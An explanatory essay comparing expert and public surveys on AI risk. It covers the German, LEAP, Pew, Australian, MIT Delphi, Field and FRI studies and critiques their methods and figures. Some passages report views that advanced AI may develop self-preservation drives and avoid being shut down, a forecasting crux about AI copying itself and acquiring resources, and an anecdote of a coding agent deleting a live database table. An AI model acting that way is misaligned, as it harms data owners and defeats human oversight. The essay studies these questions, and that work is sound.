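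Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years, from "teaches students" to "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. For each rating they ticked one of six boxes, which the researchers converted to a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood of 25 therefore means that the average answer leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that the development has a 25% chance.

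| Average over all statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall verdict | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more from AI than the public did, and considered it less risky and more useful. But these averages depend on which statements were on the list. Many described AI doing useful work, and some of the widest gaps in perceived risk were for those statements. For AI that flies aeroplanes by itself, the experts' average risk rating was −13 and the public's was 37. For self-driving cars, the averages were −11 and 36.

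The pattern for harmful developments was different:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 71 | 55 | 62 | 46 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
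| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

The public rated loneliness and AI slipping out of human control higher than the experts did, while the experts gave higher ratings to surveillance, bias and crime, which already happen with existing systems. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so an expert average could easily be off by 25 points. The ten-point gap in ratings of the risk of criminal misuse may therefore be due to chance, but the gaps of more than 50 points in likelihood ratings are too large to be.

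On whether humanity will end, the public's average answer was −20, which is on the "will not happen" side but much less firmly than the experts' −76. Careless answers, which pull an average towards zero, probably explain some of the difference. Almost everyone would presumably agree that the end of humanity would be very bad, yet the public's average rating of how good or bad it would be was only −43, against −81 for the experts. If careful lay respondents had also averaged −81, nearly half of the public's answers to that question would have to be random. That is an extreme assumption, since the researchers had already removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. But even if the same share of the likelihood answers were random, the careful lay respondents would have averaged about −37 for likelihood, still far above the experts.

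Oddly, experts rated the personal risk from AI destroying humanity at 31, well below the 74 they gave to AI knowing everything about them. They rated risk without being told to suppose that the event had happened, so they may have given a low rating because they didn't believe it would. When they were told to suppose it for their overall verdict, they gave one of the lowest scores in the survey.

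Across the whole study, likelihood and risk ratings were only weakly related. Participants who gave higher likelihood ratings on average also tended to give slightly higher risk ratings, with a correlation of 0.14 among the experts, which could be chance, and 0.21 among the public. This is only limited evidence against the idea that people generally see less risk in developments they think unlikely, because each person's averages mix harmful developments with welcome ones. A better test would use only the statements about harmful developments.

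Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risk and benefit each contributed to a person's overall judgment of AI. Benefit counted 3.2 times as much as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public. The weights for benefit were similar in both groups, so the difference came mainly from risk, which had a weight of 0.20 for experts and 0.36 for the public.

That analysis compares people, to see whether those who see more risk in AI also like it less. The researchers then compared statements, to see whether those rated riskier were also rated less favorably. In this second comparison, risk had almost the same weight in both groups (0.48 and 0.50), and benefit counted only about 1.6 times as much as risk for the experts and 1.4 times for the public. So the experts who see more risk in AI don't like it much less overall, but when experts judge a particular development,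 risk lowers their opinion of it about as much as it lowers the public's.

The study has other limits. Most of the experts worked in Germany, 78% were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. A typical participant spent under ten minutes on the whole survey, which included 75 ratings. The researchers acknowledge that people answering this quickly mostly report a first impression. They left out the fifth rating, of the risk to society, because it tracked personal risk so closely. The single rating of risk also mixes likelihood with severity.

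### When experts are the more worried group

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP's first results, when the panel had 339 experts. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

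The experts also expected the event fairly soon. They thought that, if it happens at all, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of a 31% chance by 2035, only slightly below the public's figure for 2050.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. A lay respondent who read "AI-driven event" and imagined a robot uprising would have had a much less likely event in mind than an expert who imagined a faulty update to a power grid.

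The lay panel is also atypical of the public because it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for differences in age or education but not easily for a greater willingness to complete long forecasting surveys.

In the same wave, experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI only a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

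| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median estimates for 2050 and 2100 were five times higher under rapid progress, and the estimate for 2030 was more than twelve times higher. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a harm would ever grow this large, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

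The institute's summary gives the experts' medians for catastrophe but not the public's, so experts may be more worried than the public only about smaller harms. Brauner and colleagues' findings suggest the same pattern, since their experts rated several familiar harms as more likely than the public did but the end of humanity as much less likely.

### What Americans and AI experts agree on

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares much larger samples. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults recruited through random sampling of home addresses. Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI-related conferences and who confirmed that their work concerned AI.

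| Share who say that... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| they are highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| they are highly concerned about less human connection | 37% | 57% |
| they have little or no confidence that government will regulate AI well | 53% | 62% |
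| they have little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| they are highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| they want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| they are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public differ by about 50 points at the top of the table and do not differ at the bottom. They disagree most about whether AI will be good for people and their work, and hardly at all about false information or bias. Only about one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

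These answers are two years old, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. Because the questions are about concern, the two groups may also be worried about false information for different reasons. But the survey covers enough subjects to help test explanations of the gap, because a good explanation should also account for the subjects where there is no gap.

### How much knowledge explains

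The public may worry more because it knows less about AI. Knowledge does seem to affect what people expect AI to do, since experts who use these systems every day know how well they already work. In the German study, experts rated the likelihood of AI carrying out medical diagnoses at 79, while the public rated it at 47. For AI helping respondents with their own tasks, the ratings were 87 among experts and 39 among the public.

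People who know more about AI don't always worry less about it, so ignorance may not be the main cause of worry. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and co-authors in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. They also cite work from the same year in which people with more technical competence trusted AI more. Both results could be right, since someone can trust a system to do its job and still think its spread is dangerous.

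The LEAP results are harder to explain this way. The more knowledgeable group gave a higher probability of harm than the public, and the superforecasters, who needn't know much about AI, gave a higher one still. Perhaps superforecasters are better at adding up the many separate ways an event could happen over 24 years. If the risk were the same every year, the public's 35% would be about 1.7% a year and the superforecasters' 70% about 4.8%. A lay respondent could reach the lower answer by estimating the risk for next year and adding only a little for the later years.

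Knowledge also doesn't explain why the experts and the public in the American survey agree so closely about inaccurate information. Most people can see a chatbot get something wrong without having technical training.

### Different values

Experts and the public might agree about what AI will do but disagree about whether it would be good. The clearest example in the German study is the statement that AI "destroys many jobs". Experts rated its likelihood at 57 and its risk at 46, while the public rated them at 46 and 49. Because so few experts answered, these differences are negligible. But when participants rated how good or bad it would be if it came true, the experts averaged 3 and the public −34.

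Experts and the public may differ over job losses because they hold different beliefs about the economy or different values. An expert may expect the lost jobs to be dull ones that better jobs will replace, or she may value cheaper goods more than steady work. The survey can't show which. Brauner and colleagues cite a comparison of 375 lay people and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which lack of knowledge didn't fully explain the differences in perceived risk and values also seemed to matter.

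Some of the public's worries are about harms that a count of deaths or dollars would leave out. One is the loss of human connection, where the gap between experts and the public is 20 points. In his introduction to an interview with Eileen Yam, who directs science research at the centre that ran the American survey, Robert Wiblin describes people who fear that AI will deprive their children of curiosity and critical thinking. An expert could agree that this will happen and still consider it a small loss compared with the benefit of better medicine.

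But the two groups' values can't be very far apart. Across the 71 statements, they largely agreed on which developments would be better or worse than others (their average verdicts had a correlation of 0.86) and agreed less on which ones to expect (0.73 for their likelihood ratings). The public's verdicts were mostly lower, which could reflect different values or different expectations of who would benefit.

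### Who gains and who bears the harm

AI experts are well placed to gain from AI because it has raised demand for their skills and they can use it better than most people. In the American survey, 15% of experts expected AI to harm them personally, compared with 43% of the public.

This explanation fits that survey's results better than the others do. The gaps are wide on jobs and personal benefit, where an AI researcher and a cashier can expect very different futures, but almost disappear on false information and elections, where both face the same consequences. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that many experts would accept this explanation. The experts it surveyed judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and placed the main responsibility for addressing them on developers and governing bodies. MIT's researchers point out that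 this gives those best placed to reduce the risks less reason to do so.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain these differences, however. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and 62% of experts expected fewer for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. So experts don't just overlook job losses that fall on other people. Experts also worry less than the public about human connection, even though they have friends and children too.

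Lay people think about others as well as themselves, and many of those who worry about jobs may be worrying about other people's jobs. In an earlier survey from the same centre, described in Communications of the ACM, 62% of 11,004 American adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers within 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves.

It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because people who like AI for other reasons may be more willing to say it will benefit them, as the affect heuristic would predict. Researchers could learn more by comparing people with similar knowledge but different prospects, such as programmers who own shares in an AI company and programmers whose employers are replacing programmers with AI.

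### Trust in companies and governments

Distrust of companies can't by itself explain why the public worries more about AI than experts do. It might contribute, because people who can't check a technology for themselves have to rely on those who make and regulate it. But in the American data, the two groups differed by only 4 points on distrust of companies, compared with 39 points on whether AI will be good for the country. In interviews that Jensen and co-authors held with 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts, which Brauner and colleagues summarise, both groups likewise complained that AI is opaque and that profit drives its development.

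Trust may better explain differences among experts. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. On this question, university experts were closer to the public than to experts in business.

The same level of distrust in AI companies could affect experts and the public differently. An expert who distrusts a company may know how to test its product or where to find a better one, while a clerk whose employer installs the product has to use it. To test this, researchers would have to check whether distrust lowers expectations of AI more among the public than among experts.

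### Who becomes an expert

Experts may be optimistic because people who think AI will be good for the world are more likely to choose a career in it. Their optimism would then be weaker evidence that AI is safe. Surveys can also overstate experts' optimism if enthusiasts are more willing to take part. Of the roughly 450 AI researchers contacted for the German study, 139 went past the first page of the survey.

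Men outnumbered women among the American experts, but this explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the United States. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, which would narrow the 39-point gap by roughly 6 points. Even the women among the experts were more hopeful than the men among the public, 22% of whom expected AI to be good for the country.

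Expert samples can also over-represent worried people, because those who fear an AI catastrophe often go to work on preventing one. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* compares concerned participants, mostly experts in the field, with sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. A sample of AI safety researchers would therefore probably give very different estimates from a sample of conference speakers.

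The LEAP experts seem fairly moderate. Murphy and colleagues report that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Yet the experts gave a deadly or very costly AI event a 62% chance. Selection could make experts too hopeful about AI as a whole even if they still think some things may go wrong.

To find out how much selection matters, researchers would need to survey students before they choose a field, then follow both those who go into AI and those who don't. Surveys of people who are already experts can't show this.

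### What people took the question to mean

The three studies mostly asked about different things, which may be enough to explain why the LEAP result seems to contradict the others. The Americans gave an overall opinion of AI's effect on the country. The Germans gave impressions of many good and bad developments. The LEAP participants gave a probability for one kind of harm and weren't asked to weigh it against any benefits.

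One person could easily give the experts' answers to all three questions. She might think that AI will cure diseases and raise incomes, that it poses little danger to her, and that it will probably kill 50 people in one accident somewhere in the world by 2050. Similarly, most people expect another fatal air crash somewhere in the next 24 years and still consider aeroplanes a good thing.

The public's answers also vary a great deal with the question. In the Politico poll, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but the median probability from LEAP's public respondents was 35% for an event that might kill as few as 50 people. The two results are easier to reconcile if many of those who chose "moderate risk" had a very small probability in mind, or meant that the idea worried them.

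Differences in question wording can't explain every gap between experts and the public, because the two groups also differ when a single study asks them identical questions. But they may still interpret the same words differently. A conference speaker may take "AI" to mean software that analyzes medical scans, while a member of the public may think first of a chatbot that does their child's homework. Researchers could easily check this by asking people what they had in mind when they answered.

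### How much risk people will accept

Two people can agree that a harm has a 2% chance of happening and still disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to run that risk. Events may prove their estimate right or wrong, but whether the risk is tolerable is a judgement that depends on the benefits, the alternatives and who consented.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares the public's expectations of AI safety with experts' assessments of AI risk. It reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who argues for AI-specific regulation, puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and says experts' assessments of AI risk are at least 4,000 times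 higher.

The article gives some of the inputs but not the calculation. Multiplying 4,000 by 150 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which roughly matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. AI isn't killing that many people now, so the figure must average the deaths from a possible future catastrophe over many years. The lowest forecast he cites is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Converting that into deaths per year requires an assumption about how many people the catastrophe would kill.

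If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today, a 2% chance of it would mean 160 million expected deaths, or about 2.1 million a year over 75 years, which is 14,000 times the aviation figure. If it killed 10% of them, the ratio would be 1,400. The title's ratio of 4,000 corresponds to a catastrophe that kills about 28% of humanity on average. The ratio could therefore be several times higher or lower, depending on the assumed death toll, which the reader can't see.

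The comparison also mixes two kinds of evidence. The aviation figure comes from counting crashes over a very large number of flights, while the AI figure comes from forecasts of something that has never happened, made by experts who disagree widely. The ratio of "4,000 times" therefore sounds more precise than it is, but AI would fall far short of the aviation standard at any risk near 2%.

It is also unclear what the 94% were asking for. Few people know the death rate per flight, and many respondents probably meant that AI should be very safe and that someone independent should check it. They may have been thinking of the chatbot on their phone rather than the combined effect of every AI system until 2100. Each use of a product could meet a strict standard while the industry as a whole still created a risk of catastrophe.

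Other questions in the survey specified the risk of catastrophe. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that reduced the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life. These answers are better evidence of how much risk people will tolerate, because respondents can accept the stated probability without having their own opinion about AI. The questions are still hypothetical, though, and respondents give up nothing by supporting a delay in a survey, so someone waiting for a new cancer drug might answer differently.

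If these answers reflect what people would really accept, the public and the experts could agree on the size of the risk and still want different policies. Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk, while the LEAP experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% even with slow progress. But some experts would refuse that risk too. In a Delphi study, experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, said in a University of Queensland (2026) news release that risks at that level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

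One expert's remark doesn't show how much risk experts in general would accept. Researchers could easily put the Australian trade-offs to experts, with the same probabilities and delays. If experts accepted a 1% risk much more often than the public did, the two groups would disagree about what is tolerable, even if they agreed on every forecast.

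## Why experts disagree with one another

Two experts who give different odds of an AI catastrophe may disagree about what AI will do or about what counts as a catastrophe. Both kinds of disagreement appear in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), which reports a Delphi study run from September to November 2025. In the study, 272 experts from 37 countries answered the same questions in several rounds and saw the group's answers between rounds.

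The experts considered 24 risks, including fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For example, putting 15 points on "catastrophic" for fraud meant giving it a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The experts scored only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Between rounds, they saw charts of one another's ratings and their colleagues' comments with an AI-written summary, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

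They scored each risk under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Average chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
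| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design that let an AI system do mass harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimated probability above 10%. These figures are imprecise averages of opinions, although MIT's summary of the study makes them sound like measurements by stating that the risks "carry" that probability. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 28%, so the order of the top few risks means little.

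The 18 figures can't be added up, either. If each were an independent risk of 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if they all described the same catastrophe, it would be 10%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the categories overlap. For example, a company in a race might release a system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, a single disaster that would fit three of the four rows in the table.

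### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". According to MIT FutureTech, the researchers told experts to use the highest level that a risk reached in any of the ten. A risk that killed nobody would count as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses. The University of Queensland news release lists deaths, money and democracy as alternatives, but a reader who remembers only the million deaths will think the experts' judgment was much more frightening than it was.

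The alternatives also differ greatly in severity. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The scale puts that loss on the same level as a million deaths. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

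The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but it was raised after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Some experts still thought the new threshold was too easy to reach. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale has no such threshold, but $20 billion a year for five years comes to $100 billion, so this expert was probably adding up the losses from many ordinary frauds. Anyone who read the question this way could give fraud a high chance of catastrophe without expecting any single disaster.

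Experts also had to decide what to compare the harm with. One described a formula that overestimates kidney function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and sometimes die waiting. The harm could include all of those deaths, or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover. The same choice arises for cyberattacks and scams, which caused large losses before criminals had AI.

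Other experts set a much higher bar. One thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, because it would have to coincide with something like a widespread collapse of institutions. Another gave opaque AI systems only a small chance of causing harm, arguing that any damage should be counted under other risks on the list. An average of answers based on such different readings is hard to interpret, even if every expert answered carefully.

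### What safeguards would change

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. But five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance.

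The chance of catastrophe fell furthest for some of the risks that started highest. This may mean that experts think those risks are easier to reduce, or only that higher figures had further to fall. The chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while the chance from concentration of power fell by about two-fifths. One expert thought that developers could reduce competition fairly easily by forming a jointly owned insurance company and policing each other through it. Another argued that concentration of power is hard to reverse by technical means because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

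The researchers deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, and admit that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry doesn't economise on safety. Two experts who agreed about AI could still give different odds if one pictured a cheap, weak policy and the other pictured strict regulation.

### A top worry with a low severity score

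The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency, ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity.

One reason may be that different people answered the two questions. All the experts could choose overreliance as a top concern, but only the 111 who said they knew about it could score its severity. The others may know of the most alarming cases and few of the ordinary ones. Or the 111 may be used to the problem and underrate it.

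The scale probably contributes to the disagreement too. None of its ten kinds of harm covers losing the habit of thinking for oneself or having fewer friends. An expert who chose overreliance as a top concern described a gradual erosion of judgement that "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse. She could expect few deaths and modest financial losses by 2030 and, without contradiction, still worry about overreliance more than about almost anything else, because the damage would be lasting and the scale doesn't measure it.

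### Disagreements that further rounds didn't settle

Most of the panel expected substantial harm from AI, but experts differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without precedents, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about risks like cybercrime, for which past losses give some guide. Some experts changed their answers after reading one another's reasons, while others read them and kept their original answers. One expert raised his scores for competition after reading comments that traced severe harms to companies cutting corners.

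Some disputes were about values. The experts also rated who should be responsible for dealing with each risk. One compared AI with a knife, arguing that if we blame the maker for knife crime, we will end up with blunt knives and criminals will use clubs. Another replied, in effect, that developers should take most of the responsibility because they choose the training data and design that determine what a system does. The researchers think better evidence could settle who is most exposed to a risk, but not who ought to be held responsible for it.

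### Two panels and similar odds

Experts on the LEAP forecasting panel gave a harmful AI event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it came at all. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, though the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the experts' individual products. Even so, it is surprising that the Delphi experts gave some single risks a higher chance of causing what looks like far more harm.

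| | LEAP, 2026 | Delphi study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | At least 50 | More than 1 million |
| Damage or financial loss needed | $100 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Other ways to qualify | None | Eight other kinds of harm |
| Deadline | 2031 | Late 2030 |
| Average used | Median | Mean |
| Result | About 15% for any AI-driven event | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone |

The threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher in the Delphi study than in the LEAP question, but the threshold for money is nearly the same. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the LEAP question as being about a "harm event", which suggests a single occurrence. If some Delphi experts added up five years of scams or lost wages, the Delphi threshold for money was easier to reach than LEAP's.

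The eight other kinds of harm also make a catastrophe easier to reach. If an expert gives a risk a 2% chance of reaching the top level in each of the ten areas, and treats the areas as independent, the chance that it reaches the top level in at least one is 18%. In practice the effect would be smaller because the areas are related. If a country loses its democracy, for example, its citizens will probably lose their privacy too.

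Using means instead of medians can also make a large difference. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean answer to the general extinction question was more than three times the median. A similar ratio would put the Delphi median for dangerous capabilities below 7%. The Delphi data are public, so anyone can calculate the real medians and see how much of the gap disappears.

Recruitment may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The Delphi researchers defined experts as people who know about identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. Almost all of the participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked at a leading AI company. Some volunteered through a public form. The researchers also approached 826 people by email or through colleagues, and 20% of them took part. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's organisers chose their 339 experts from across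 industry, academia and policy. Someone who builds AI products but rarely thinks about their dangers could more easily have joined LEAP's panel than the Delphi one.

In the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers mentioned earlier, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The question differs too much from the Delphi one for a direct comparison, but the result is a reminder that people who study AI risk are a small and unusual part of the profession. They may worry more than other researchers or know more about the subject, and their survey answers alone can't show which explains the difference.

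The Delphi experts also judged their own fields, which the researchers mention as a possible source of bias. Someone who has spent years studying AI-designed weapons presumably thought the danger was important to begin with, and may find such an attack easier to picture than a colleague would. Overreliance is a partial counterexample, since its specialists gave it a low severity score while the full panel ranked it fairly high as a concern.

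The researchers add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The two groups differ less over smaller harms, and LEAP's superforecasters thought its harm event was more likely than the experts did. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. According to the Delphi paper, the tournament's estimates for an AI disaster killing at least 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

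The Delphi team is somewhat reassured that online forecasting platforms gave estimates within an order of magnitude of its own on comparable questions. But 2.2% is within an order of magnitude of 21.5%, and the two would justify very different policies. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post, discusses a forecasting question with the same two thresholds, a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters thought this less likely than a $1 trillion disaster before 2070, which they put at 44%. The post infers that they expect much of the danger to come after 2030, whereas the Delphi experts had to estimate the danger before then.

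Of these explanations, the definition of catastrophe probably matters most, especially when results are reported as means. If one expert in ten believed existing losses met the threshold and answered 100%, while the other nine answered 10%, the mean would be 19%. Researchers could test this by giving the Delphi panel LEAP's question, word for word.

### Tools or agents

Experts would still disagree even if they used identical definitions, because they picture advanced AI differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

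Experts' answers tended to form two groups. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent thought advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

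Many respondents don't fit neatly into either group. In the survey, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. This position is sensible, since someone can think that a 50% estimate is absurd and that a 1% risk deserves serious work.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
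|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The groups differed widely on whether existing methods can produce AGI, but only slightly on whether advanced systems would try to preserve themselves. So an academic may accept much of the safety researchers' argument about advanced AI and still not worry, because she doubts that anyone is close to building it. Industry engineers were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time,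 so the table gives no sign that they resent it.

The safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven respondents, because all nine averages are whole sevenths (1.29 is nine sevenths, for example). Most of the safety researchers also came through a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. The comparison between academics and industry is more informative about the wider profession, and it shows only a small difference.

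Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the survey's table, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The abstract's figure of only 21% who had heard of it can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

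Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with better explanations of the basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the correlation between knowing these concepts and worrying about AI has other possible causes. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The terms come from a literature written largely by worried people, so knowing them partly reflects contact with that group. Sceptics can also understand and reject the idea that AI will resist being switched off, even if they don't know the technical term for it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, though it isn't obvious that knowing these would change anyone's view of future systems.

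In the Delphi comments, one sceptical expert wrote that today's AI tools aren't advanced enough to create their own goals, and doubted that companies would release any that were. Another sceptic thought harm would come from human values that developers had built into a system. A worried expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, long enough for a system with the wrong goals to carry out a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. He thought it quite likely that nobody would notice the wrong goals in time.

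Part of this argument is about the word "goal". One expert cited a social media story about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, and suggested that the deletion was a step in some larger task. He was willing to call that step a goal, even if it is nothing like a human one, because the owner loses the data either way. He wrote that the result would be mayhem if an agent did the same to an airline passenger database. A sceptic could agree with all of this and still consider it a software fault that engineers can find and fix, rather than the start of a struggle for control.

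One expert took a middle view. He expected many narrow systems within five years, each pursuing a limited aim such as making a profit or running a power grid smoothly. These could do a lot of moderate damage without any single system taking over. He therefore gave less weight to the extremes of a harmless or disastrous outcome than he would have if he expected one superintelligent AI.

### What happens when the two sides talk

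If experts disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt at such a discussion in April and May 2023, between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

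For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer to a leading crux would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

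Measuring changes of opinion in percentage points makes the sceptics look less open to evidence than they may be. If a sceptic's estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap between her and a concerned participant would shrink by only about one point. The concerned participant could narrow the gap by about as much with a relatively small change, from 20% to 19%.

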